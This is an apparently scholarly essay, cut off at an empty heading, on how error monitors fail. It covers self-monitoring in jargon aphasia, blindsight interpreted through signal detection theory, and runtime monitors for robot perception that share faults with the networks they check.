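Marshall, Robson and colleagues (1998), in *Why Does Monitoring Fail in Jargon Aphasia?*, described four people who failed to monitor their speech even though their comprehension seemed good enough to detect their errors. Roelofs cites a woman with the opposite pattern. She had severe auditory agnosia, an inability to recognise sounds, and did badly at identifying typing, a cow mooing or a familiar melody, but she could monitor her own speech. These cases form a double dissociation between understanding speech and detecting one's own errors. Nickels and Howard (1995), in *Phonological errors in aphasic naming*, also found no relationship between auditory comprehension and self-correction in 15 people with aphasia.

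Roelofs argues that the perceptual loop can explain both patterns. In his version, speakers use the comprehension system to understand their own speech, and a separate process compares what they understood with what they planned. A person with damage only to the comparison process would understand other people but miss their own errors. The woman with agnosia could have monitored her speech through the inner loop, which does not depend on hearing. She did rather well at picking out items whose names rhymed, a task that requires inner speech.

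This is a plausible account of her case, but it weakens the theory's main prediction. Roelofs accepts that good comprehension is neither necessary nor sufficient for good monitoring, so an ordinary comprehension test can no longer count strongly against the theory. To test it, researchers would need to measure the inner loop and the comparison separately.

### Conflict between candidate words

In 2011 Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed that the production system supplies its own error signal. In their model, a picture of a cat activates features of its meaning, such as being an animal. These features activate the word "cat" and, more weakly, the word "dog", because the two animals share some features. After a fixed number of steps, the model selects the most active word, then selects speech sounds in a similar way. Activation is noisy, so the model sometimes selects the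 wrong word.

Usually one word is far ahead of the others. When two are almost level, the choice is close to a toss-up and an error is more likely. Burgess and Nozari calculate this conflict at the moment of selection as:

conflict = ln(1 / |activation of "cat" − activation of "dog"|)

Conflict increases as the gap narrows. The monitor flags a response as an error if the conflict exceeds a criterion. The activations below are invented for illustration.

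| Speaker and response | "cat" | "dog" | Gap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, says "cat" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Healthy, says "dog" | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Brain-damaged, says "cat" | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| Brain-damaged, says "dog" | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

For the healthy speaker, a criterion of 2 separates the error from the correct answer. In the model, brain damage weakens the connections between meanings and words. The picture then gives "cat" only a small advantage, and noise has more influence on which word the speaker selects. Conflict is high whether the answer is right or wrong, so a criterion of 2 would make the speaker reject both. A criterion of 3.7 would only just separate these two answers. If the gap on the correct answer shrank from 0.03 to 0.02, its conflict would equal the error's.

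A speaker with this damage has to either reject many correct words or let many errors pass. Nozari assumes that people prefer not to reject correct words, so those with weaker connections should miss more errors. The monitor itself could still be intact. This would be a common-cause failure, because the weak connections both produce the errors and degrade the signal that the monitor needs to detect them. A robot's monitor has a similar weakness if it relies on the same internal features as the system it checks.

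The theory also explains how people can reject a word without knowing the right one. Nozari compares the monitor to a smoke detector, which responds to smoke without detecting the fire itself. In a study by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz, people with aphasia rejected an answer without offering another for 38% of errors of meaning, but only 8% of errors of sound.

### Does production or comprehension predict error detection?

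Nozari, Dell and Schwartz tested the theory on 29 people with aphasia, who named pictures from the Philadelphia Naming Test. They counted an error as detected if the person tried another answer ("dog... cow") or rejected the first one ("dog... no"). They used the model to estimate the strength of each person's connections between meanings and words, and between words and speech sounds. Nozari's 2011 thesis on the work, *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, reports that error detection correlated strongly with these measures of production but not significantly with comprehension.

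The relationship was also specific to the type of error. People with weak connections between meanings and words tended to miss errors such as "dog" for "cat", and people with weak connections between words and sounds tended to miss errors such as "cap" for "cat". The strength of either connection did not predict detection of the other kind of error. Nozari also found a link between production and error detection in 62 children and in 20 bilingual people speaking their second language, so the link is not limited to people with brain damage.

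Roelofs objects that the patients rejected their answers after saying them aloud, so they may have heard the errors rather than detected them internally. Nozari replies that if patients were only listening to the finished word, their ability to detect an error should not depend on where in the production system it arose. Her reply is convincing against a theory in which the monitor has only the spoken word, but less so against Roelofs's version of the loop, which compares production and comprehension at several levels.

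The examiners may also have inadvertently helped some patients notice their errors. Nozari notes in *Criteria for error detection and repair in aphasia*, the coding rules filed with her thesis, that examiners gave no praise after an error, and that some patients might have taken the silence as a hint. She had no solution for this.

Dean and colleagues found the opposite in their 48 participants, who named 40 line drawings. People who were better at matching spoken words to pictures tried to correct more of their errors (β = 0.48). Naming ability made almost no difference (β = 0.02) once the researchers accounted for comprehension and reasoning.

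Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Dean's team counted descriptions of the object, comments and pauses of at least two seconds as self-correction, but speakers may do some of these things while searching for a word, without having detected an error. The team's single naming score also combined problems with choosing words and finding sounds, which Nozari's group had separated. But these differences do not explain why comprehension predicted self-correction in one group but not the other. Dean's result is good evidence that comprehension contributes to at least some corrections.

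Evidence from recovery and treatment is also mixed. A person's jargon may fade because production is recovering or because better monitoring helps the person hold back errors. Eaton's *The evolution of jargon aphasia* notes that earlier case reports offer evidence for both changes and suggest that they can occur together. The conflict account predicts that better production should improve monitoring, but general recovery could also improve both. However, one of Marshall's patients got better at monitoring after therapy but not at naming. This is hard to explain with the conflict account, because stronger connections should have improved both. Marshall's team thought that therapy had strengthened his knowledge of what the practised words meant, which gave him something to check his answers against.

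### Errors heard in a recording

Poor comprehension does not seem to explain every case in which people miss their own speech errors, because some detect the errors better in a recording. Shuren, Hammond and colleagues (1995), in *Attention and anosognosia*, described a man with jargon aphasia and preserved auditory comprehension who was unaware of his errors while speaking but could detect them in a recording. Maher, Rothi and Heilman (1994), in *Lack of error awareness in an aphasic patient with relatively preserved auditory comprehension*, found that a man with only mildly impaired comprehension also detected his errors better in a recording.

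Like the woman who recognised her paralysis after watching herself on video, both men had the knowledge to recognise at least some of their failures, so lost comprehension cannot explain why they missed those errors while speaking. Shuren and colleagues suggest that their patient did not have enough attention to speak and listen at once. This fits the perceptual loop, since Levelt thought that monitoring requires attention. It also fits the conflict account, whose proponents accept that people can use comprehension to check what they have said aloud. A patient with a poor conflict signal would have to rely on listening, and might be unable to do it while talking.

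Limited attention cannot fully explain why Maher's patient missed his own errors. He recognised more errors in a recording of the examiner than in a recording of himself, although he only had to listen in both cases. The examiner's errors may have been clearer, or he may have been reluctant to find fault with his own speech. He had not lost all auditory feedback either, because his speech changed when the researchers played his voice back to him with a delay. Maher and colleagues concluded that poor comprehension, failed feedback, limited attention and psychological denial might each contribute, but that none alone could explain his behaviour.

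### Confident errors and other objections

Conflict depends on the gap between two words, not on which word is ahead. If "dog" reached 0.50 and "cat" only 0.10, the conflict would be 0.92, the same as for the healthy speaker's correct answer. The monitor would miss the error, though the speaker might still catch it by listening. Such errors may be rare in healthy people, but brain damage could make one wrong word win every time. Nozari's coding rules include a category for patients who give the same unrelated word, such as "deodorant", to one picture after another. Nozari attributes this habit to how the connections are set. The repeated word would presumably win easily and cause little conflict.

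Conflict alone also does not predict how people adapt to difficulty. In one experiment, participants described cartoons with sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window". They made more errors on the second object than on the first, but repaired a larger proportion of those errors. When Burgess and Nozari simulated the task, their basic model repaired a slightly smaller proportion of errors on the second object than on the first (59%, compared with 62%). They then added a control loop that strengthens the model's input at positions where conflict has been high.

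Other evidence against the account comes from a task without speech. Steinhauser, Maier and Hübner (2008), in *Modeling Behavioral Measures of Error Detection in Choice Tasks*, asked people to signal their own errors in a task that required ignoring distracting symbols. A response-monitoring model fitted the results better than a conflict-monitoring model did. This is only indirect evidence about speech, because choosing a button is much simpler than choosing a word. Roelofs also cites a study of bilingual picture naming in which the brain's electrical response to errors became smaller as conflict increased, whereas a conflict monitor should make it larger.

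### More than one monitor

Nozari does not think one mechanism can monitor all of speech. For pronunciation, she accepts models like the one for arm movements, in which the brain predicts how a word will sound and feel and compares this with the result. Such a comparison requires separate representations of the planned movement and its sensory outcome. She knows of no evidence that people have separate stores of words for speaking and understanding, so she proposes conflict as the signal for errors in word choice.

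A 2024 study, *Pars Opercularis Underlies Efferent Predictions and Successful Auditory Feedback Processing in Speech*, tested how people monitor their pronunciation after a left-hemisphere stroke. The brain normally responds less to a person's own voice during speech than to a recording of it, which suggests that it predicts the sound. People with aphasia did not differ significantly from healthy people in this reduction, or in how far they corrected slightly off-target vowels as they spoke, but they made more errors in a simple word-production task. Among those with aphasia, the amount of surviving tissue in the pars opercularis, in the lower frontal lobe, predicted both the reduction and the vowel correction. The study may have missed a real impairment, because the syllables were simple and some healthy participants did not show the expected reduction either. But it suggests that some people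 with aphasia can still adjust a vowel while saying the wrong word.

Monitoring before speaking may also differ from monitoring afterwards. *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production*, also from 2024, cites studies in which the two involved partly different brain activity. Someone with lasting jargon aphasia may therefore have a poor conflict signal before each word and too little attention to notice the error when they hear it. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the conflict signal and attention in the same patients, then comparing the errors the patients catch while speaking with those they catch in a recording.

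## Blindsight: correct answers about things reported as unseen

In blindsight, the reverse of Anton syndrome, people give correct answers about things they say they cannot see. Most researchers think visual information guides these answers without any conscious sight. Critics think these people do see something, but so faintly or strangely that they don't call it seeing.

### From Helen to DB

An early clue came from Helen, a rhesus monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. A year after the operation she seemed completely blind. His student Humphrey knew that her eyes still sent signals to the midbrain along an ancient pathway that frogs use to see. He began offering her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

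Unlike Helen, human patients can say whether they saw something. In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost reported that people with damage to the primary visual cortex could move their eyes towards stimuli in the half of the visual field where they were blind. Weiskrantz's group published its experiments on DB the next year. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) stresses the importance in this early work of forced-choice tests, where the person has to pick one of a fixed set of answers, even if it feels like a guess.

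Besides pointing at lights, DB could tell an X from an O and horizontal lines from vertical ones, and he did better when the figures were larger. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes later tests in which his success disappeared once the figures being compared contained lines of the same orientations. For example, he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. He was probably responding to the directions of individual lines and may not have seen the shapes. His case is also hard to interpret because metal clips in his brain have prevented researchers from mapping the damage precisely, and because he later regained some sight.

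Researchers have studied a man known as GY even more closely. A traffic accident at the age of eight destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere and left him blind on the right, except near the centre of his gaze. As a boy he often walked into lamp-posts. In some experiments he can identify the direction of movement almost perfectly. In a 1997 test, a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which interval it was. When he knew where to expect the disc, he was right 98% of the time at one position and 97% at another.

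These scores are unusually high. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris, 2013) reports that people with blindsight usually answer 60–70% of questions about unseen stimuli correctly when guessing would give 50%, though some reach 85%.

DB and GY could rely on the sighted half of their visual field in daily life. A third patient, TN, could not, because he had damage on both sides of the brain. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he walked down a corridor unaided and avoided the obstacles in it. This is the most striking of the three demonstrations, but it is a single case, and Phillips notes that it is controversial.

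### Routes around the primary visual cortex

Most signals from the eye pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, and from there to areas that process movement, colour and shape. Two smaller routes bypass the primary visual cortex. Some cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus connect directly to later visual areas, especially V5 (also called MT), which processes movement. Other signals go from the eye to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, then through a relay called the pulvinar to the later visual areas. Humphrey thought Helen used this midbrain route.

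The direct route from the lateral geniculate nucleus is better supported. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* (Hadid and Lepore, 2017) describes an experiment on monkeys without a primary visual cortex. When researchers temporarily switched off the lateral geniculate nucleus, the monkeys could no longer detect things in the blind area. In a study of 17 people with damage to the primary visual cortex, all of those with blindsight had an intact connection from this nucleus to V5, an area that processes movement. But the study used moving stimuli to test for blindsight, which may have favoured a route to V5.

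People with blindsight may also use different routes. The superior colliculus gets no signals from the eye's blue-sensitive cells, and in some experiments blindsight disappears when the stimulus is blue. But GY is especially good at noticing blue, so he probably uses a different route for it. His brain may also be atypical, since scans show its connections have changed considerably since his childhood accident.

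*Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (2025) compared the location of brain damage in 39 patients with their performance on up to three tests of remaining vision. The amount of damage to the primary visual cortex did not predict performance on any of the tests. Damage to V5 severely impaired performance on all three, but some patients with an intact V5 had no remaining vision. The strongest predictor of poor performance was damage to the outer part of the optic radiation, the bundle of fibres that carries signals from the lateral geniculate nucleus to the cortex. Most of these patients would have looked equally blind on a standard eye test, whether or not they had kept some visual ability.

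Some researchers argue that the spared routes cannot support conscious vision, because in healthy people they guide eye movements without awareness. But the routes might contribute to experience when they are all that remains. Neuroscientists also disagree about which brain activity makes sight conscious, as Phillips points out, so mapping the routes cannot settle whether they support conscious vision.

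### Reports of nothing and reports of a feeling

Weiskrantz distinguished two types of blindsight. In type 1, the person reports no awareness of the stimulus. In type 2, the person has a feeling that something happened but denies seeing it. The same person can show both types. GY often reports this feeling when the stimulus has high contrast and moves quickly, but usually reports nothing when it is faint and still.

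Patients struggle to describe the feeling. DB said that the X felt "jagged" and the O "smooth". GY compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow against a black background. Another of Weiskrantz's patients, EY, could reach for a light but said that it looked like "nothing at all". Only some of these descriptions sound visual. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) counts any experience of the stimulus as awareness, whether or not it resembles sight, so on that definition type 2 blindsight is not unconscious perception.

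In 2019 Clémentine Garric and colleagues described what seemed to be the opposite of blindsight, which they called "blindsense". They gave patients a scale that included the answer "I felt something" between unsure and "I saw something". About half the patients could sense when a stimulus was present, but did no better than chance when forced to answer questions about it. This is puzzling because someone who can sense when a stimulus is present should be able to say whether one appeared. Phillips (2019), in *Making Sense*, re-examined the data from two of the patients and concluded that they probably could detect the stimuli but were very reluctant to say so, which made their ability hard to estimate.

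### How one weak signal can produce both denial and success

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can detect something from how willing they are to say they detected it. Suppose the brain's response to one location on a screen varies randomly, even when the screen is blank. We can set the average response to a blank screen at 0 and measure responses in standard deviations. A faint light raises the average to 1. The person's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, so here d′ = 1.

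The person says "yes, I saw it" when their internal response is stronger than a threshold called the criterion. If the criterion is 2.5, the average response to the light falls 1.5 standard deviations short, so the person reports seeing only about 7% of the lights.

Suppose the light appears in one of two intervals and the person has to say which. They can pick the interval with the stronger response, however weak both responses are. The difference between the two responses averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, because both responses vary. The person is therefore correct with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

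| Criterion | Lights reported as seen | Blank screens reported as lights | Correct choices between two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 76% |

The person in the last row says they saw almost none of the lights, yet still chooses well. The few lights they do report don't explain this, because they also choose correctly about 75% of the time on trials where neither response exceeds the criterion.

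A researcher who looked only at the 7% would think that the person was almost blind. The false reports on blank screens reveal the real sensitivity. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), a study of people who fail to notice things they are not attending to, gives the standard formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts each percentage into standard deviations. For the last row of the table, this gives −1.5 − (−2.5) = 1, the correct sensitivity.

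Correct answers about something a person denies seeing are therefore not enough to show unconscious sight. The person may have a weak experience and a high standard for calling it "seeing", which Phillips and Block call the "problem of the criterion". The example does not show that the weak responses are conscious either, because signal detection theory describes how strong a response is and when a person reports it, but not what the person experiences.

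### The case for degraded vision

John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith made the criterion argument against blindsight in 1983. They also suggested that light might scatter inside the eye onto parts of the retina that serve the sighted part of the visual field, or that small islands of the primary visual cortex might survive. Surviving islands probably explain some patients' abilities, but other patients have blindsight with no working tissue in the primary visual cortex.

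Experiments on healthy people show that a high criterion can imitate blindsight. Lloyd and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the back of the brain to disrupt vision just after volunteers were shown a faint tilted bar. The volunteers often said they had seen nothing but still identified the tilt better than chance. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as artificial blindsight. When Lloyd's team calculated d′, however, the volunteers were no more sensitive when choosing the tilt than when reporting whether they saw the bar. The pulses can cause illusory flashes, so the volunteers may have raised their criterion to avoid reporting flashes as bars.

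A small change in wording can greatly affect patients' responses. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth mapped GY's blind area in 2001 by flashing a bright spot in different places. He hardly responded on the blind side when told to press a button if he saw something, but he responded in much of the blind area when told to press it if he was "aware" of something. Weiskrantz had noticed the same effect in EY. Phillips argues that the word "see" makes patients set a higher criterion for responding. However, patients may understand the two words differently. GY could be aware that something had happened without having a visual experience of it.

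GY's abilities suggest what such an experience might be like. He could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly when it appeared suddenly, but not when researchers uncovered it slowly. With red and blue, his score dropped from 92% to 48% if he kept his eyes closed until the patch was in place. Iona Alexander and Alan Cowey, who ran these tests, concluded that he detects sudden events that stand out to different degrees. He might notice a stronger event with one colour than the other without seeing either colour. Phillips thinks a person who sees only that something has changed has little reason to describe it as seeing.

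This would be an uneven loss of vision, not just a dimmer version of normal sight. An injury could spare or even sharpen one visual ability while destroying others, which could explain why patients sometimes perform better on the blind side, as DB did with certain stimuli. Such results are one argument against degraded vision, but they do not show that the remaining ability is unconscious.

### A finer scale for GR and SL

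A yes-or-no question may also hide weak experiences. *Seeing without Seeing?* tested this in GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right part of her visual field after a haemorrhage. She had to say whether a briefly shown figure was a triangle, circle or square, and whether she had seen it. On her blind side, she said she had not seen 26 of 33 figures, but she correctly identified 12 of those 26. Morten Overgaard and his colleagues then repeated the test with four answers in place of yes or no: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". This time, her accuracy increased with the clarity she reported, on both sides. The researchers concluded that her vision on the blind side was degraded but conscious.

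GR's case is weak evidence for that conclusion because her blindsight was never very convincing. With three figures to choose from, guessing would produce at least 12 correct answers out of 26 about one time in eight. She also identified six of the seven figures that she did report seeing. Her accuracy and awareness may have been related from the start, and there may have been too few trials to show it.

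Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, add that the figures appeared in 11 places and for three different durations, so GR may simply have seen the easier ones. Their study kept the place and duration constant. They tested SL, a 45-year-old woman, with 320 trials for each of five features. A stroke had completely destroyed her left primary visual cortex. In the first experiment she said whether she had perceived the feature or guessed, and in the second she rated her experience on the four-point scale. The table gives her accuracy; guessing would give 50%.

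| Feature | "Guessed" (first experiment) | "No experience" (second experiment) | "Brief glimpse" (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 57%* | 55% | 53% |
| Colour | 60%* | 50% | 51% |
| Contrast | 61%* | Too few trials | 66%* |
| Moving stripes | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| Moving bar | 55%* | 47% | 51% |

*Significantly better than chance.*

Mazzi and colleagues conclude that SL's blindsight disappeared once she could report faint experiences. The results fit this interpretation only for contrast, and even there the test is incomplete, because she chose "no experience" on fewer than 1% of trials, too few to measure how well she does without any experience. For the other features, she was not reliably better than chance in the second experiment even when she reported a glimpse, so the results do not show that her earlier success was conscious. Her accuracy for orientation barely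 changed, from 57% in the first experiment to 55% in the second. The 55% was not significant partly because it came from only about 126 trials, compared with 316 in the first experiment.

SL reported perceiving the feature on only 11% of trials in the first experiment, but reported some experience on 65% of trials with the finer scale. The questions differed as well as the scales, and a person can glimpse that something was there without perceiving its colour. SL rarely reported a glimpse of orientation, colour or the moving bar when the screen was blank. Hadid and Lepore accept that she was aware of something but doubt that her experience was visual, because she could not describe what she saw.

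*How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* warns that researchers can make the opposite error. They may miss real unconscious perception if they count a person as unconscious of a stimulus only when the person reports no experience at all. SL may have had an experience that played no part in her answers. To show that experience explains blindsight, researchers would have to find that patients experience the feature they are asked about and answer more accurately when they experience it.

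### Still patterns and an unstable criterion

If a high criterion were the whole explanation, a patient would be equally sensitive when choosing between two intervals and when saying yes or no. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this on GY in 1997. After they allowed for the advantage of having two intervals to compare, GY was more sensitive to stationary patterns on his blind side when choosing than when saying yes or no. Healthy people showed no such difference with stimuli they could barely see.

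Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) added moving patterns in *Blindsight and visual awareness* and found no difference in sensitivity for them. GY's criterion was about 2 standard deviations above the unbiased point, which lies halfway between the average responses to a blank screen and to the stimulus. The criterion of 2.5 in the example is just as extreme, because the unbiased point there is 0.5. A high criterion can therefore explain why GY denies seeing movement that he detects, but it does not by itself explain his results with still patterns.

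Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The animals were more sensitive when choosing a location than when indicating whether anything had appeared. Faint stimuli on the healthy side produced no such gap. GY's result is therefore probably not peculiar to one heavily tested man.

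Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion might drift from trial to trial. Drift would make him look less sensitive in a yes-or-no test but would not affect a choice between two intervals. For example, if the criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, a true sensitivity of 1 would appear to be 0.71 (1/√2). They found patterns in the order of GY's answers that fit this explanation. Phillips accepts it because it would allow a single conscious signal to guide both kinds of answer.

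Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, ask why the criterion should drift only for still patterns. Phillips suggests that patients have few past experiences on the blind side to help them keep the criterion steady. Michel and Lau reply that this should affect moving patterns too. They think the criterion drifts because GY doesn't consciously see still patterns and so has nothing to anchor it to. Phillips could answer that patients have more practice with movement, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence that patients use their blind side in everyday life. Drift explains the measurements well, but it doesn't show whether the signal is conscious.

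### Betting on an answer

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey tried to measure awareness without asking about it, by having GY bet a small or a large amount on each of his answers. If he knew when he had detected something, he should have bet more when he was right and less when he was wrong. He answered correctly 70% of the time but placed the better bet on only 48% of trials. They took this to mean that he was unaware of the information behind his answers.

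GY's bets could reflect loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who dislikes losing may bet little even on an answer that is probably right. High bets also don't prove that a person knows which answers are right, because someone who is right 70% of the time and bets at even odds wins the most on average by betting high on every trial.

A 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues dealt with the problem of caution. They weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of sighted-side trials and 3% of blind-side trials. He placed high bets equally often on both sides, so loss aversion cannot explain the difference. But his bets tracked his accuracy less well on the blind side. Michel and Lau conclude that GY knew he was generally doing well there but could not tell which answers were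 right.

Phillips replies that equal accuracy does not mean equal experience. A colour-blind driver may use position to recognise a red traffic light as reliably as other drivers do, while seeing something different. GY may likewise use an odd experience on his blind side but hesitate to call it awareness. Michel and Lau object that this assumes an experience only to explain why GY doesn't report one. They add that his reports also vary within the blind side. In the 1997 disc experiment, his awareness depended on where the disc appeared, but his accuracy did not change correspondingly.

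In another test, GY had to choose where a pattern was *not*. Someone who consciously saw the pattern could easily point to the other place. When a high-contrast pattern appeared on his blind side, GY wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64%). Persaud and Cowey argued in 2008 that he could not use the information flexibly because it was unconscious. Phillips suggests instead that GY may have chosen the place with the stronger signal as usual, and switched only when he was sure he had seen something. If his criterion for having seen something was high, he would almost never have switched.

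The matched experiment is the best evidence that GY has lost some self-knowledge as well as sight. It is less clear evidence that he has lost experience, since even healthy people are imperfect at judging which of their answers are right. Information may fade, or new noise may enter, between the answer and the bet.

### A criterion set for undamaged sight

In 2012 Yoshiaki Ko and Hakwan Lau proposed an explanation for why the criterion is so high. The brain learns where to set the criterion from the signals it normally receives. On their account, damage to the primary visual cortex weakens these signals, but the brain does not lower the criterion to match.

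Suppose that before the injury a light produced an average response of 5. With a criterion of 2.5, halfway between 0 and 5, the person would detect more than 99% of lights and rarely mistake a blank screen for one. After the injury, the same light produces an average response of 1. If the criterion stays at 2.5, it is too high for the damaged sight, and the person reports only 7% of lights, as in the earlier example.

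The idea could also explain GY's matched performance if the damage reduces noise as well as signals. Sensitivity depends on the ratio between them, so a small signal with little noise can be as easy to detect as a larger, noisier one. Suppose that a weak stimulus produces an average response of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 on the sighted side, and that both figures are 0.41 on the blind side. Sensitivity is then 1 on both sides, but a shared criterion of 1.18 would produce reports of awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side, even if GY had no special reluctance to report awareness on his blind side. These values were chosen to fit his reports, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

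It is less clear why the brain would fail to adjust. GY's accident happened in childhood, and he has since taken part in years of experiments. Michel and Lau think his continued difficulty in judging individual answers shows that he has little conscious experience to learn from. If his experiences were merely unfamiliar, practice should have helped, since people can learn to use devices that turn images into touch or sound.

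Even if Ko and Lau are right about the criterion, their proposal is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Michel and Lau distinguish a response criterion, which determines what a person says, from a perceptual criterion, which determines whether a signal becomes an experience. A perceptual criterion would explain why nobody briefly sees an elephant each time brain cells that respond to elephants fire at random. If GY's unadjusted criterion is perceptual, signals below it guide his guesses without his seeing anything. If it is a response criterion, he sees something but doesn't report it.

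Michel and Lau have some evidence that criteria can be perceptual. In one experiment, researchers unpredictably changed the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex of mice from trial to trial, and the animals' criterion shifted too quickly for a deliberate change of strategy. Phillips answers that a single criterion for responses is simpler, and that changes in wording and answer scales are more likely to affect what patients say than what they see. Michel and Lau can accept this effect of wording, because instructions might move the response criterion without moving the perceptual one.

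In *Deflating inflation*, Abid (2019) questions whether reports and confidence can measure experience. Ko and Lau explained patterns of behaviour because experience is hard to define, but they assumed that those patterns reflect it. Abid points out that confidence does not always match experience. A person with closed eyes may be confident about what is in front of them, and a philosophy student who has begun to doubt everything can still see well. A model could therefore predict every answer GY gives and every bet he makes without showing what, if anything, he sees.

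The dispute also affects theories of consciousness that rely on blindsight. Michel and Lau cite blindsight as evidence that consciousness is more than a strong signal. Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, finds this too simple. If consciousness partly consists of signal strength, holding signal strength constant while studying consciousness would be like holding bone length constant while studying height. *Better Methods Won't Achieve Consensus* argues that better measurements alone cannot settle the matter, because researchers must first agree on how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness.

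This problem is worse in animal studies. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* (2026) notes that monkeys cannot explicitly deny seeing something that they respond to. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026), mice were given a way to do something similar by learning to run to a target on the left or right if there was one, and otherwise to a target in the centre. After losing the primary visual cortex on one side, they behaved as if blind on the opposite side. The researchers conclude that conscious vision may require the hippocampus. But a mouse might also choose the centre because it detects the side target only weakly and is unsure. Its choice measures what it is willing to act on, just as "I didn't see it" measures what a patient is willing to report.

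### Unused ability

Whether or not GY has faint experiences, "I can't see anything there" is a poor description of what he can do. A doctor who maps blindness by asking patients to press a button when they see a light measures their sensitivity to the light together with their criterion for reporting it. The map may therefore mark areas as blind where the patient could still detect a light if forced to choose. Asking which of two intervals contained the light would reveal that ability without requiring anyone to decide what counts as seeing.

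GY's bets show that people can correct a mistaken view of their own performance overall and still misjudge individual answers, as some people with Alzheimer's disease do. Feedback can teach GY that he often guesses well, but to judge a single guess he needs a usable signal at that moment.

If Ko and Lau are right, an injury to sight can also make self-assessment inaccurate without damaging the process behind it. The monitor would still apply its old criterion correctly, but that criterion would no longer suit the signals it receives. This would be an unusual common-cause failure, because the same injury would both weaken vision and make the monitor underestimate what remains.

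The underestimate can affect what people do. People with blindsight rarely act on things in their blind area without prompting, perhaps because they set as high a criterion for acting as for reporting. They have no reason to reach for something they don't believe is there, though many researchers treat their inaction as a sign that the vision is unconscious. Stoerig found that some patients detected stimuli equally well without a cue, so prompting is not always necessary. Helen, too, eventually moved around on her own, but only after Humphrey had rewarded her for trying to see.

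## Robot perception: when the monitor shares the fault

Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a corridor towards a closed glass door. A neural network marks each part of the robot's camera image as clear or blocked, and it marks the door as clear. The robot will hit the door unless something else, such as a runtime monitor, detects the mistake. A runtime monitor watches a machine while it operates and raises an alarm when the machine is failing or about to fail.

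| What the monitor uses | What it can catch | What can blind it too |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | Images that leave the network close to undecided | An error made with high confidence |
| The network's internal features | Unusual activity inside the network | Glass that produces the same features as an empty corridor |
| A separate network on the same camera | Glare, blur and other conditions that often cause errors | A frozen image, or an obstacle that leaves no trace in the picture |
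| Another sensor, or the robot's own motion | Disagreement between two sources | Fog that affects both sensors, or an error in how the robot aligns them |

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose perception fails on 1% of frames and the monitor misses 5% of those failures. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the failures, the proportion of frames that fail unnoticed is:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

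Now suppose that a fifth of the failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as dirt on a lens that both use. The monitor misses all of these and 5% of the rest:

0.01 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.0024, or 0.24%

At 30 frames a second, unnoticed failures rise from 54 an hour to about 259, nearly five times as many.

A better monitor would help little. If it missed only 1% of the failures that do not blind it, the total would fall from 0.24% to 0.21%, because the shared fault alone accounts for 0.20%. The problem is also easy to overlook in testing, because a developer who tests the monitor only with clean lenses will measure a miss rate of 5%, but the rate in use will be 24%.

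### Confidence scores

The simplest monitor is a rule that stops the robot when the network's confidence is low. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), developers cannot rely on raw confidence scores to detect failures because networks can be wrong with high confidence. The rule would also stop the robot whenever the network was right but had low confidence, so the robot would get little done.

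Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, studied a drone that used one camera to estimate how far away trees were. They compared two ways of predicting its errors: the distance estimator's own confidence and a separate monitor. The monitor saw only the camera images, not the drone's distance estimates, yet it was better at picking out the images that led to large errors. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a less accurate method of estimating distance, confidence did little better than chance, which they attribute to its dependence on the unreliable system. In the conflict-based account of speech monitoring, brain damage similarly weakens both word choice and the signal that reveals errors.

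However, the separate monitor had also learned from thousands of examples of the drone's errors, while the confidence score had no such training. Some of the monitor's advantage may have come from this training rather than from its independence.

### Feature collapse

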